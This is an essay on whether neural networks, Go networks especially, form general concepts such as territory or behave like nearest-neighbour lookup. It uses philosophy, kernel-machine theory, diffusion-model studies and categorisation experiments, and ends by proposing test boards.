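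David Hume agreed with Berkeley in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and added an account of how memory makes this possible. A general word brings one example to mind, together with a readiness to recall others when we need them. If we think of an equilateral triangle and conclude that all triangles have three equal angles, other triangles will come to mind and show us that this is false. On this account, a Go player who thought "a long wall always encloses territory" would recall a wall with a gap. Nearest-neighbour lookup instead recalls the most similar case, whether or not it is relevant.

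If Berkeley and Hume are right, a system could store only particular boards and still satisfy all four criteria. It would need a very good way of choosing which boards to recall and which of their features to ignore, and much of its concept of territory would lie in that choice. I think this is a good reason to test what a system can do with its representations before arguing about whether they are general or particular.

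Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must also be able to think that John is sad and that Harry is happy. He called this the generality constraint. Similarly, a system that represents one corner as Black's and another as open to invasion should be able to represent either corner in either way. This supports the criteria of generality and use. But the constraint only requires being able to have these thoughts, not judging correctly whether they are true, so a weak player who is often wrong about who owns a corner can still satisfy it.

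Cameron Buckner's 2018 paper *Empiricism without magic* applies the older debate to deep convolutional networks, which scan an image for the same small patterns at every location. He argues that their successive layers perform "transformational abstraction", converting examples into formats that tolerate more and more "nuisance variation", such as changes in an object's position or pose. This could explain how a system gets from particular triangles to something like Locke's general idea without forming an impossible picture. The account best explains invariance to such changes. In Go, though, a difference at one point can be irrelevant on one board and open a wall on another, so a network also has to learn when it can ignore a difference.

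### Human concepts have edges too

People would fail these criteria in some cases, and we don't usually conclude that they lack the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites NASA's definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, which might include viruses but exclude mules. *Problems in the Rules of Life, Death, and Seki (1)* reports that Go rules theorists have repeatedly tried and failed to define living and dead groups directly and rigorously. Ordinary players also make plain mistakes. When van der Werf looked at finished games whose recorded scores disagreed with his program's, the players were wrong more often than the program.

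One reply is to separate cases that have no settled answer from cases that people get wrong. Japanese rules declare a group in the position called "bent four in the corner" dead regardless of the rest of the board, while van der Werf's program had to play the position out. When rule sets disagree, siding with one of them doesn't mean that a system lacks the concept. A finished board under the Tromp-Taylor rules, however, has only one correct score. A person who gets it wrong can usually retrace the paths and correct the mistake, which suggests that she had the concept and applied it carelessly.

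A defender of neural networks can ask for the same allowance, because a program can search longer when the network's first evaluation is wrong, as a person can look again. This is reasonable if the longer search removes the errors, but less convincing if the program keeps miscounting the liberties of the same kind of group however many positions it examines. Even then, the program might have a concept that works on ordinary boards and fails on rare ones, so it makes more sense to judge how far a system meets each criterion than to set a single pass mark.

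## Whether a trained network is a nearest-neighbour system in disguise

A trained Go network stores only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and none of the positions it learned from. Even so, Domingos (2020) proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that such a network in one sense acts as though it compared each new board with all the old ones. How much this tells us about whether the network has a notion of territory depends on which boards count as similar.

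### The theorem

A kernel machine answers a new case x with

y(x) = Σ a_i·K(x, x_i) + b.

This is the weighted sum of similarities from the parity example, with the training cases as the stored cases x_i. The similarity measure K, called the kernel, no longer has to be bell-shaped.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little to reduce the loss, a measure of the total error on the training cases. Domingos worked out how these changes affect the network's answer for a board x outside the training set.

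1. For each training board x_i, the gradient ∇y(x_i) lists how much the network's answer would change if each weight increased slightly. To correct its answer for x_i, training moves the weights along this gradient.
2. Moving the weights also changes the answer for x. The change is proportional to ∇y(x)·∇y(x_i), the dot product of the two gradients, which we get by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
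3. Adding these changes over all training boards and the whole of training gives the final answer:

y(x) = y₀(x) − Σ_i ∫ L'_i(t)·K_t(x, x_i) dt.

Here y₀ is the untrained network's answer, K_t is the dot product from step 2 at time t, and L'_i(t) is the slope of the loss for board i. If the loss is the squared error, L'_i is the current answer minus the correct one, up to a constant factor.

Two boards are similar in this sense when correcting the network on one moves its answer for the other in the same direction. Domingos adds up K_t over the whole of training, calls the result the path kernel, and rewrites the formula as a kernel machine that uses it.

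From this he concludes, in his slides for *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, that deep networks are "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". Many researchers believe instead that deep networks discover new representations of their data. In his view, the weights are all the training examples laid on top of one another. This would explain how a network can match a new board against millions of old ones without storing them separately, and why its performance can drop quickly the further a new case is from the nearest training example.

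The proof assumes that the network's answer varies smoothly with the weights and that training takes infinitely small steps. For steps of ordinary size, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, show that the formula holds up to an error on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. One of their networks took 10,000 steps of size 0.01, which gives a sum of 1, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a close match. Large networks also tend to be trained with methods such as momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. Domingos thinks the theorem probably extends to such methods but has not proved it.

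### Where an abstraction could sit

In an ordinary kernel machine each a_i is a fixed number, but Domingos acknowledges that in his version the a_i depend on the new case x. If that is allowed, any function f, including flood fill, counts as a kernel machine. With m training cases and a kernel K that is never zero, setting b = 0 and a_i(x) = f(x) / (m·K(x, x_i)) makes the sum equal f(x).

The formula in step 3 avoids this problem because L'_i(t) does not depend on x, which is why Courtois and colleagues find it easier to interpret. But it uses a different similarity measure at each moment of training. The network's final answer adds up the outputs of many kernel machines, and the theorem does not rule out that their similarity measures come to reflect territory.

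The 5x5 boards from earlier show what such a measure could do. Suppose a system forecasts the score as

y = w₁·(Black's stones − White's stones) + w₂·(Black's territory − White's territory),

with flood fill supplying the territory and training supplying the two weights. The gradient of y for a board is just its two differences.

| Board | Stone difference | Territory difference | Correct score |
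|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0 | 5 | Black by 5 |
| Shifted walls | 0 | −5 | White by 5 |
| Gap in Black's wall | −1 | −5 | White by 6 |

The board with the gap differs from the stored board at one point and from the shifted board at 15. But under the new measure, its similarity to the stored board is (−1 × 0) + (−5 × 5) = −25, and its similarity to the shifted board is +25. It is now close to the shifted board because White leads by the same amount of territory on both.

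If both weights start at zero and we train the system on the stored and shifted boards, w₂ rises to 1 and w₁ stays at 0, because neither board has a stone difference. The system then forecasts that White wins the gap board by 5, which is the right winner but one point off. If we add a third training board with a single black stone on it, which Black wins by 25, both weights become 1. The system then scores every finished board of any size correctly. It is a kernel machine with three training examples, but nearly all of its skill comes from the flood fill inside its similarity measure.

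A programmer put flood fill into the kernel by hand, and training might do the same. In many networks, the last layer only takes a weighted sum of the activations below it, which are the numbers the earlier layers compute. Courtois and colleagues point out that the gradient of the output with respect to these weights is then the list of activations. If training makes one activation follow the territory difference, that difference becomes part of the kernel.

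Domingos would object that this is not really discovery. He thinks gradient descent only selects among predefined features, because the architecture fixes in advance which functions the network can compute, and hence which gradients are available. But a network with millions of weights offers an enormous range of similarity measures, and selecting one that follows territory would give the network much of what we mean by a notion of territory. His own example supports this, since the peaks of a sine wave can be any distance apart, yet they are all close under a kernel based on gradients.

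His conclusion is more convincing when the kernel stays fixed during training, as it does in linear models like the one above and in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks. Each a_i then no longer depends on x, and training doesn't change the similarity measure, so the network learns no features. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, prove a related limit for ordinary networks. If gradient descent can learn something whatever the data distribution, a reasonably small combination of random features can approximate it too. Any large advantage from learned features must therefore depend on the data distribution. Positions from sensible Go games may well have a distribution that gives this advantage, but then we have no guarantee that it extends to positions such games never produce.

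### Networks that fill in shapes

Courtois and colleagues tested the theorem's implications on a task similar to scoring a Go board. They trained a network on 10,000 examples to colour in the inside of a shape, given its outline. The task has a short, exact rule, which is to start outside the shape at the left of each row and switch between outside and inside every time the row crosses the outline.

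The network scored 99.80 per cent on overlap, which is the area shared by its answer and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. It also filled in some tricky shapes unlike those in training, but its overlap fell to 51 per cent on an even more convoluted one. A network that had learned the exact rule would have filled in that shape correctly too, so this one had at best an approximate concept of "inside".

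They then reduced the task to a single row of 128 digits, in which each 1 marks a crossing. The correct output at each place is the parity of the digits so far, a kind of function on which lookup fails. They designed a network that could represent the exact rule and trained it on 10,000 of the roughly 10¹⁴ rows with ten crossings. The network learned the rule when its layers were wide enough. Its error was about one in ten million on rows with twenty crossings, more than it had trained on. Small changes to the design made the results much worse. The network failed to learn when one filter was widened, and with added layers its error grew from about 0.0001 on rows with four crossings to 0.01 on rows with twenty.

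A smaller experiment used plain gradient descent, the method the theorem covers. Each row had 64 places and two crossings, and the network had to classify whether the middle of the row lay between them. The rows closest to a new row share one crossing with it, and about half of them have a different answer, so copying the answer of the nearest row is nearly useless. After training on 1,024 rows, the network classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly.

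Courtois and colleagues conclude that a network learns only from similarity and that nothing guarantees it will extrapolate. The second claim seems right. But a network can be approximately a kernel machine and still have learned an exact rule, as their small networks show, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a Go network has a concept of territory.

### Two meanings of interpolation

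People often make the same charge by saying that networks "merely interpolate". Mitra used "interpolate" to mean fitting a curve through every training example, but two other meanings matter more here.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation using the convex hull of the training set. This hull contains every weighted average of the training cases, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For points in a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A network interpolates when a new case lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

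In many dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. The same problem arises even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve, if the curve winds through all d dimensions.

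Balestriero and colleagues found that almost all new pictures also lie outside the hull of the training pictures in a trained network's internal representation. The image network they tested represents each picture by 512 numbers. When they looked at only 10 of these numbers, 90 per cent of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull. With 20 numbers it was 26 per cent, and with 30 it was 1 per cent. They argue that, since such networks classify new pictures well, lying outside the hull is no sign that a network will fail.

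This is a good argument against explaining a network's success by saying that it stays within the hull, but it doesn't show that networks have concepts. Suppose we encode each point of a Go board with two digits, 10 for a black stone, 01 for a white one and 00 for an empty point. An average of 0s and 1s is 0 or 1 only if all of them are the same, so no board is an average of other boards. Even the crudest lookup player therefore extrapolates, in this sense, on every board it has not stored, including the board with the gap, which it scores wrongly.

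The result can also change with the encoding, even when the game stays the same. If we write 1 for Black, −1 for White and 0 for empty, the empty board is the average of a board with one black stone and a board with one white stone on the same point, so this encoding places it inside their convex hull.

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, uses "interpolation" differently from Balestriero. In his book *Deep Learning with Python*, he says that networks generalize by interpolating on a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions within the space of all possible inputs. Photographs of faces, for instance, make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. A reader's summary in Alex's Notes adds that we can always morph one point on the manifold into another along a path that never leaves it. The halfway point on a path between two faces is therefore another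 face, whereas averaging their pixels, as in Balestriero's definition, would usually produce a blurred double exposure.

Chollet concludes that deep networks are capable only of local generalization. They handle new cases that vary in ways the training data cover densely, such as a cat in different light, but their outputs quickly stop making sense on other inputs. He contrasts this with extreme generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike any seen before using little or no new data.

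If we told a Go player that the left and right edges of the 5x5 board were now joined, she could still score the finished board from earlier. Column 5 would touch column 1, so all 15 empty points would form one region next to stones of both colours, and Black's 15 to 10 win would become a 5 to 5 draw. She could work this out without ever having seen such a board because she knows what a path is, and doing so would show extreme generalization.

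The best evidence for Chollet's view is that performance collapses when cases differ enough from the training examples, as it did on the convoluted outline. He also argues that networks are bad at step-by-step rules because they compute by smooth transformations, and he cites networks that learn to add long numbers almost perfectly. The exact parity network is a counterexample, though its design was unusually well suited to the task. Some of his claims about language models also look weaker now that newer models solve many of his ARC-AGI puzzles.

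Balestriero and Chollet could both be right, because a new case can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still be on a manifold that the data cover well. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which uses the hull definition, reports that image networks extrapolate to every test picture, but only to a "significant yet limited" extent. It therefore seems more useful to ask how far a new case is from the training data, and in which respects, than whether it is inside the hull.

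Chollet's definition has its own difficulty in Go: legal boards can't differ by fractions of a stone, so the smooth path between two boards would have to run through the network's internal representation. If that representation keeps territory and drops the positions of the walls, interpolating in it may give correct answers for boards very unlike the training boards. We then have to ask again what the learned similarity measure contains.

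*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain smooth functions of infinitely many variables, the error outside the training region can still shrink as a power law, though possibly a slower one than inside it. A Go score jumps when a single stone disappears, so such results give little reason to expect a network to extrapolate well when judging territory.

### Pictures made from patches

Researchers have written down a lookup rule that predicts individual outputs for one kind of network, the kind used in diffusion models. A diffusion model makes pictures by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, a network estimates what the clean picture looks like. If the network made the best possible estimate from its training images, it would average them, weighted by their similarity to the noisy picture, much as in Nosofsky's model of categories. As the noise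 decreased, the most similar image would get nearly all the weight, and the model would copy it.

Real models also produce new pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace this to two limits of convolutional networks. The estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it, and the network does the same calculation at every location. Under these limits, the best estimate is still a similarity-weighted lookup, but of patches. Each patch of the new picture drifts towards the most similar patch from any place in any training image. (Real networks can also use the picture's edges to tell where a patch is.)

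Suppose the training set has only two images, one all black and one all white, and the patches are 3x3. The patch system can then generate a vast number of black and white patterns. The only requirement is that every pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They matched the formula's patch sizes to the networks, but otherwise the formula used only the training images. For the best network on each of four datasets, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 means a perfect prediction. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages the patches are only about five pixels wide, so the network draws each leg without information about how many others there are.

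This is strong evidence that a trained network can be close to a nearest-neighbour system, and it shows that new outputs don't rule this out. Territory, like the number of legs, can depend on something far away. A Go network with enough layers can do better than a small patch allows, because each 3x3 convolution carries information one point further. Eighteen layers are enough to cross a 19x19 board in a straight line, though following a winding path takes more.

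The account fits less well when networks are less local. Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another directly. For one such network, the patch formula's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for looking up whole images. The network often seemed to produce a coherent object where the formula produced a patchwork.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, doubt that locality is the whole explanation. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the picture in three steps, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four steps it mostly copied training photographs, and with two it produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which leaves the patch size unchanged, made the faces blurry. They argue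 that a model succeeds only when its architecture suits the data. If so, knowing the training data and method is not enough to tell whether a network copies.

### How an abstraction could arise in training

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how training produces abstraction, in a narrower sense than the one used so far. In a network whose inputs are red and blue squares and circles, subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction that represents shape among red things. The blue shapes give a second direction. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two. If α is 1, the network represents shape along the same direction for both colours.

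We could do the same for territory by comparing points that Black owns with points that White owns, first near the edge and then in the centre. A high score would mean that the network represents ownership the same way in both places.

For a simple linear network, they derive the score at the end of training exactly:

α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y)).

Here ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y the target answers. Each is the strength of the part that mixes shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, α is one third. If either is zero, α is 1, so targets that keep shape and colour separate can produce a perfectly abstract representation even from inputs that mix them.

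KataGo's ownership outputs look like targets of this helpful kind. A single output for who wins lacks the symmetry the theory assumes, so the formula does not apply to a network trained only on wins and losses. Go networks are also far from linear. Yang and colleagues found that more layers improve abstraction in the linear theory, while common nonlinear steps weaken it. When they trained a deep convolutional network on pictures of simple objects, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1, so training can create something like an abstraction but leave it incomplete.

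### What is left for experiment

In principle, we could settle the matter by computing a Go network's path kernel and checking whether it groups boards by stones or by territory. But Courtois and colleagues could not compute such a kernel even for their network that filled in shapes. The kernel helped them understand the network's predictions on problems with only two input numbers, but on the rows of 64 places they found it very hard to tell from the kernel alone how the network separated the two answers.

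The effects of the similarity measure are easier to observe. We can show a network two boards that differ by one stone but whose points have different owners, and two boards that share few stones but have the same owners at most points. If the network gives similar answers when the stones are similar, it is close to the simple lookup player. If it gives similar answers when the owners are similar, on boards far from its training games, calling it a kernel machine is still approximately correct, but its kernel must contain something very like territory.

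## Testing on examples where similarity and concept give different answers

A lookup player and a player with a notion of territory agree about most points on most boards, so a test that counts every point mostly measures where they agree. On the two 5x5 boards from earlier, one with a gap in Black's wall and one with shifted walls, pure lookup gets 34 of the 50 points right, so only the other 16 can distinguish the two players.

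### How to build the test

1. Choose a similarity measure, such as the Hamming distance.
2. Build a baseline that looks up its answers in the network's own training data, using that measure.
3. Work out the correct answers for a set of new boards, for example with flood fill, and keep the points where the baseline gets them wrong.
4. Count how often the network agrees with the correct answer at those points, and how often it agrees with the baseline.

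We need both counts because a point can be Black's, White's or neutral, so the network's answer may match neither. We also need more than one baseline. Five of the 16 points above hold white stones, and a system can get those right by reading off the colour of the stone. The other 11 are all on the board with the gap and are neutral for the same reason, so they count as one test case. A useful test needs many boards, and on each one the concept should give a different answer from every simple method the tester can think of.

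### Pizzas and quarters

Psychologists developed this design to find out how people sort things into categories. In 1989 Lance Rips gave people a single measurement of an object, such as the diameter of something round. He set the diameter halfway between that of a US quarter and that of the smallest pizza they could imagine, so if those were one inch and five inches, the object would be three inches across. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) reports that 63 per cent of the people asked to classify such objects chose the variable category, which is pizza in this example. Of those asked which category the object was more similar to, 69 per cent chose the fixed one, which is the quarter.

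Every quarter is two inches smaller than the object, while all but the smallest pizzas are more than two inches larger, so the object is more similar to a quarter. But the law fixes the size of a quarter, and a person who knows this will conclude that the object must be a pizza.

The result is fragile. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, people chose the variable category in 67 per cent of classifications, but their similarity judgements split evenly. When Smith and Sloman also described the object as silver-coloured, 77 per cent of people classified it as a quarter, although no quarter is three inches across. *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* (Stewart and Chater, 2002) reports that Smith and Sloman found a gap between the two judgements only when people had to justify their classifications aloud. *The Differential Effects of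 Causes on Categorization and Similarity* reports a gap without this requirement. Knowing how an object's features cause one another affected people's classifications much more than their similarity judgements.

People may still be using similarity to classify things even when their classifications clearly differ from their similarity judgments. Thibaut and Dupont taught 22 students to sort unfamiliar shapes into two categories. Every shape had four legs, grouped as one and three in category A and as two and two in category B. Many shapes also had a striking upper part typical of their category. The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the upper part of the other. Among students who had never seen such a mixture in training, 10 of 11 consistently put the new shapes in one category while judging them more similar to the other. When the training set included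 one mixed shape per category, only 2 of 11 did. Thibaut and Dupont conclude that classifying and judging similarity are the same process, applied to different features. A lookup system that compared only the legs would classify the shapes just as the students did.

People may also classify a new item by estimating the average and spread of each category and judging which category is more likely to produce it, without using stored examples or a rule. Stewart and Chater tested this with circles that had a dot somewhere on the rim. The dots' positions had a standard deviation of 11 degrees in the tight category and 28 degrees in the loose one. Each category had eight examples, and the test dot lay 28 degrees from the nearest example in each. On average, it was about 44 degrees from the centre of the tight category and 68 from the centre of the loose one, or about 4 standard deviations from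 the tight category and only 2.4 from the loose one. Nosofsky's model, which adds up similarities to stored examples, favours the tight category, while a model that uses averages and spreads favours the loose one.

People who saw the examples one at a time mostly chose the tight category, as Nosofsky's model predicts. When the difference in spread was more obvious, they switched to the loose one. In later experiments Stewart and Chater varied the spreads, and people's answers changed in ways that neither model could explain. A Go network might likewise learn how often points near a certain arrangement of stones end up as Black's, without storing boards or representing enclosure, so the test needs a baseline for this too.

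### Going beyond the examples

We can also separate the two kinds of system by testing them on cases outside the range of the training examples, where lookup tends to repeat the answer from the nearest example. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained people to match the length of one bar to the length of another according to a linear, exponential or quadratic function. The participants then extrapolated far beyond the lengths they had seen. With the quadratic function, some followed the curve closely outside the training range and others strayed far from it.

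Suppose a learner has seen the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), (4, 16) and (5, 25), and we ask it about 8. If it looks up the closest stored number, 5, it answers 25. If it has worked out the rule, it answers 64. It could also answer 52 without knowing the rule, by extending the straight line through the last two pairs. Had the true function been a straight line, this method would have given the same answer as the rule. A correct extrapolation is therefore good evidence of a concept only when simple extensions of the stored examples give a different answer.

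Whether people extrapolate also depends on the task. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment in which people learned to sort images into two categories and then saw new ones from a part of the range they had not trained on. They applied the rule to the new images when it was easy to put into words but failed to when it was hard, and later experiments found the same failure in macaques and pigeons.

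### Knowing the rule and still following the example

People who know a rule can also be misled by a similar example. In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks gave people an explicit rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals, based on whether an animal had at least two of three listed features. After practising on some animals, the participants sorted new ones. They made more mistakes when a new animal closely resembled a practised animal from the other category, even though the rule gave a clear answer.

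*Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* describes a widely accepted condition for this effect with such drawings. Each item should look like a coherent individual, because a whole animal reminds people of a similar one more readily than a list of separate properties does. A Go player may likewise remember a whole corner and its result, and overlook the one stone that makes the current corner different.

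Mistakes on misleading cases do not show that a learner lacks the concept, because it may have the concept and also be influenced by stored examples. A tester should therefore expect a network's score to fall between that of a learner using only the concept and that of a learner using only stored examples.

### The test for neural networks

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths adapted these experiments for neural networks in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2022). They call a learner rule-based if it uses the fewest features that explain the training examples, and exemplar-based if it compares new cases with the training examples on all features.

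In their illustration, a learner sees coloured shapes with made-up names. Green things are called "dax" and purple things "fep", whatever their shape. The learner must then name a green circle, which it has never seen before. The three conditions differ only in the training examples. The last column of the table gives a network's accuracy on a version of the task that uses film reviews.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer | Accuracy on film reviews |
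|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond "dax", purple circle "fep" | either | either | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep" | "dax" | "dax" | 84% |
| Partial exposure | green diamond "dax", purple diamond "fep", purple circle "fep" | "dax" | either | 30.1% |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which one the learner picks up more easily. In the zero-shot condition, both kinds of learner answer "dax", so this condition checks whether the learner has picked up colour at all.

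Partial exposure separates rule-based learners from exemplar-based ones. The "fep" examples include both a diamond and a circle, so a rule-based learner concludes that shape doesn't matter and uses colour. The purple diamond is little help to an exemplar-based learner, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle. The green diamond and the purple circle each share one feature with the green circle, so the learner has no reason to prefer either name. Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure, so a purely rule-based learner scores 0.

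For the film reviews, they trained a small network to tell positive reviews from negative. Sentiment replaced colour, and the presence of the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds of review, replaced shape. The test used reviews of one sentiment that contained the word. In the zero-shot condition, no training review contained "film", and the network got 84 per cent of the test reviews right. Under partial exposure, half of the training reviews with the opposite sentiment contained it, and accuracy dropped to 30.1 per cent. That gives an exemplar bias of 0.54.

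But an exemplar-based learner with no preference between the features should get about half the reviews right, and this network did worse because it treated "film" as a sign of the opposite sentiment. The cue-conflict result also shows that the network learned the word more easily than the sentiment. The drop therefore reflects both a bias towards easy features and a bias towards using many features. In a second experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues compared pairs of features in photographs of faces and found some exemplar bias even when both features were equally easy to learn.

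More training data can make a network worse, as happened with the faces. A network learned to tell men from women and then had to classify blond men, who were missing from its training set. It classified 75 per cent of them correctly when the training set contained no blond people, but only 60 per cent when it contained blond women. The rule it had learned without the blond women would have classified them correctly, so fitting them did not require a different rule.

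Dasgupta and colleagues checked whether the network was only reacting to the correlation between hair colour and sex by training on other mixtures with the same correlation. The drop disappeared. But this check is weaker than it seems, because in the mixture they used for the faces, a quarter of the examples in one class had the combination that was otherwise kept for testing, so the networks no longer had to extrapolate to a combination they had never seen.

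They also ran the test on simple systems whose behaviour they understood. A linear classifier showed no exemplar bias, and a method that relies only on similarity to stored points showed a large one. Small neural networks fell in between.

This measure does not apply directly to territory, because a rule-based learner in this sense ignores as many features as possible. Ownership of one point can depend on every stone in a long wall, and a Go network that used as few features as possible might end up doing something like counting stones. The tester therefore has to compare the network's output with the correct answer rather than with the simplest rule.

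### Learning from weights and from context

The same network can pass this test on one kind of information and fail it on another. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can learn from training, which changes its weights, or from examples in its input, which leave its weights unchanged.

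Each item in the experiment was a list of 64 numbers, with one feature in the first half and another in the second. When small transformers learned the partial-exposure examples in training, they followed the rule completely. When the same kind of examples appeared in the input instead, the transformers chose the two candidate names equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. A third name was also available, so we can distinguish this even split from random guessing.

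Chan and colleagues then gave language models of three sizes descriptions of coloured shapes with nonsense names. The model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based, the one with 7 billion was less so, and the one with 1 billion was almost purely exemplar-based. Small transformers also became rule-based in context if their training sequences required it. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language has enough rule-like structure to have a similar effect on large models. These results are from 2022, and current language models are far more capable.

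The finding that transformers follow rules when they learn through their weights seems to conflict with the results on film reviews and faces, where networks also learned through their weights but were swayed by an irrelevant feature. However, both the networks and the data differed. The transformers received two cleanly separated features that were equally easy to learn, whereas reviews and photographs mix many features together. A Go board is more like the reviews and photographs, because the network doesn't receive "enclosed" as a separate input. We therefore can't assume that a Go network will follow a rule just because it learned through its weights.

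### Paired boards for territory

The first of these boards comes with two variants, each of which differs from it by one added stone. The rows are numbered from the top.

```
   original       filled eye     harmless
1  . B . B W   1  B B . B W   1  . B . B W
2  B B B B W   2  B B B B W   2  B B B B W
3  W W W W W   3  W W W W W   3  W W W W W
4  . W . W .   4  . W . W .   4  . W . W .
5  . W . W .   5  . W . W .   5  W W . W .
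```

On the original board, Black's group has two eyes and is alive. Black owns 8 points and White owns 17. On the middle board, Black has filled the eye in the corner. The group now has a single liberty, and White can play there and capture all seven stones. Black has no move that saves them, so all 25 points should end up as White's, no matter whose turn it is. On the right-hand board, White has added a stone inside her own area, which doesn't change who owns any point.

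The three boards make it possible to test all four criteria for a notion of territory:

- Invariance: the forecast owners should be the same on the original and the harmless board.
- Sensitivity: Black's eight points should go to White on the board with the filled eye.
- Generality: the same should happen on larger boards, with longer groups and with eyes further apart than in the training games.
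- Use: the network's moves and its forecast of the winner should change along with the owners.

To test use, we have to make the corner decide the game, because White is ahead on all three boards. Suppose the rules give Black a bonus of 12 points. Black then wins the original and the harmless board by 20 to 17, but White wins the middle board by 25 to 12 if she captures the group. The forecast of the winner should flip only there. On White's turn, the policy should also strongly favour the group's last liberty on that board, since passing would leave Black ahead. On the original board the same move achieves nothing. (The test needs a network that takes the size of the bonus as an input.)

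Both variants are at a Hamming distance of 1 from the original. A lookup player that has stored only the original gives the original's owners for both, so it is right about the harmless stone and wrong about the filled eye. A network that predicts a change of owners whenever a stone is added makes the opposite mistake. The tester should therefore give credit only when the network gets both variants right. If a network ignores the details and guesses "changed" with probability p, independently for each variant, it earns this credit with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter.

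These boards can also detect a system that looks up small patches, as the formula that predicts diffusion models' pictures does. A 3x3 patch centred on a point in column 3 or 4 doesn't reach the corner, so the patches around Black's four points in those columns are identical on the original and the middle board, even though the points change owner. A system that judges a point from its 3x3 patch alone must get each of the four wrong on one board or the other. To detect systems that use larger patches, we can stretch the group along the edge of a 19x19 board and put the eyes at opposite ends.

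A network that fails on the middle board may just be unfamiliar with boards this small and crowded, so the other two boards serve as a control. If the network also gets those wrong, its failure on the middle board is weak evidence about territory in particular.

### Moving to a larger board

People often learn Go on a 9x9 board and later move up to 19x19. Doing the same is a fairly natural test of a program's generality. A lookup player that compares whole boards point by point could not attempt it, because the two boards have different numbers of points.

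In *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (2001) trained small networks on the 9x9 board to predict who would end up with each point. The networks applied the same weights at every location, so the weights could also be used on a larger board. Schraudolph and colleagues found the weights a suitable starting point for further training on the full-size board, but lacked the computing power to train comprehensively there. This is weak evidence of a general concept, because knowledge that needs more training on the new board may be only partly right for it.

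In *A Scalable Machine Learning Approach to Go*, Wu and Baldi (2006) went further by testing their network on a larger board without retraining it. (Lin Wu is not the developer of KataGo.) The network had about 6,000 weights and estimated the probability that Black would own each point at the end of the game. It passed information across the whole board in four diagonal directions, so one point could influence another at any distance. They trained it on 3,166 games on the 9x9 board, mostly between amateurs, and tested it on 19x19 games between professionals. The program ranked moves by the expected total area after each one.

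| Board | Random legal move | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 9x9 | 1/62 | 1/7 |
| 13x13 | 1/132 | 1/10 |
| 19x19 | 1/281 | 1/15 |

The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the move a human had played. On the 19x19 board, the best earlier system in the comparison gave that move an average probability of only 1/194. With 80 stones on the board and about 300 legal moves, the professional's move was among the network's top 30 about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

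So the network had learned something about territory that was useful on a board more than four times as large. But some of that knowledge was in its inputs. Wu and Baldi gave it the number of eyes and liberties of each group, which their program calculated exactly on a board of any size. Another input was a lookup table of 3x3 patterns. For each point in a pattern, it contained

(N_B − N_W) / (N_B + N_W + 1),

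where N_B and N_W count how often that point ended up as Black's or White's in the training games. If it went to Black nine times and to White once, the value is 8/11, or about 0.73. Looking up such statistics works equally well on a larger board, because the small patterns are the same. The test also scored moves and not the ownership forecasts themselves, so the network may have predicted many moves from local patterns while misjudging large territories.

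A better test would use the stretched version of the paired boards. Two eyes on the same edge can be at most 8 steps apart on a 9x9 board, but up to 18 on a 19x19 board. If a network trained only on the small board correctly changed its forecast for stones 18 steps from the filled eye, it could not have copied that connection from any training game. KataGo's training games already use several board sizes up to 19x19, so testing it this way would require a still larger board. Playing well on the larger board would not be enough evidence, because most moves depend on what is nearby.

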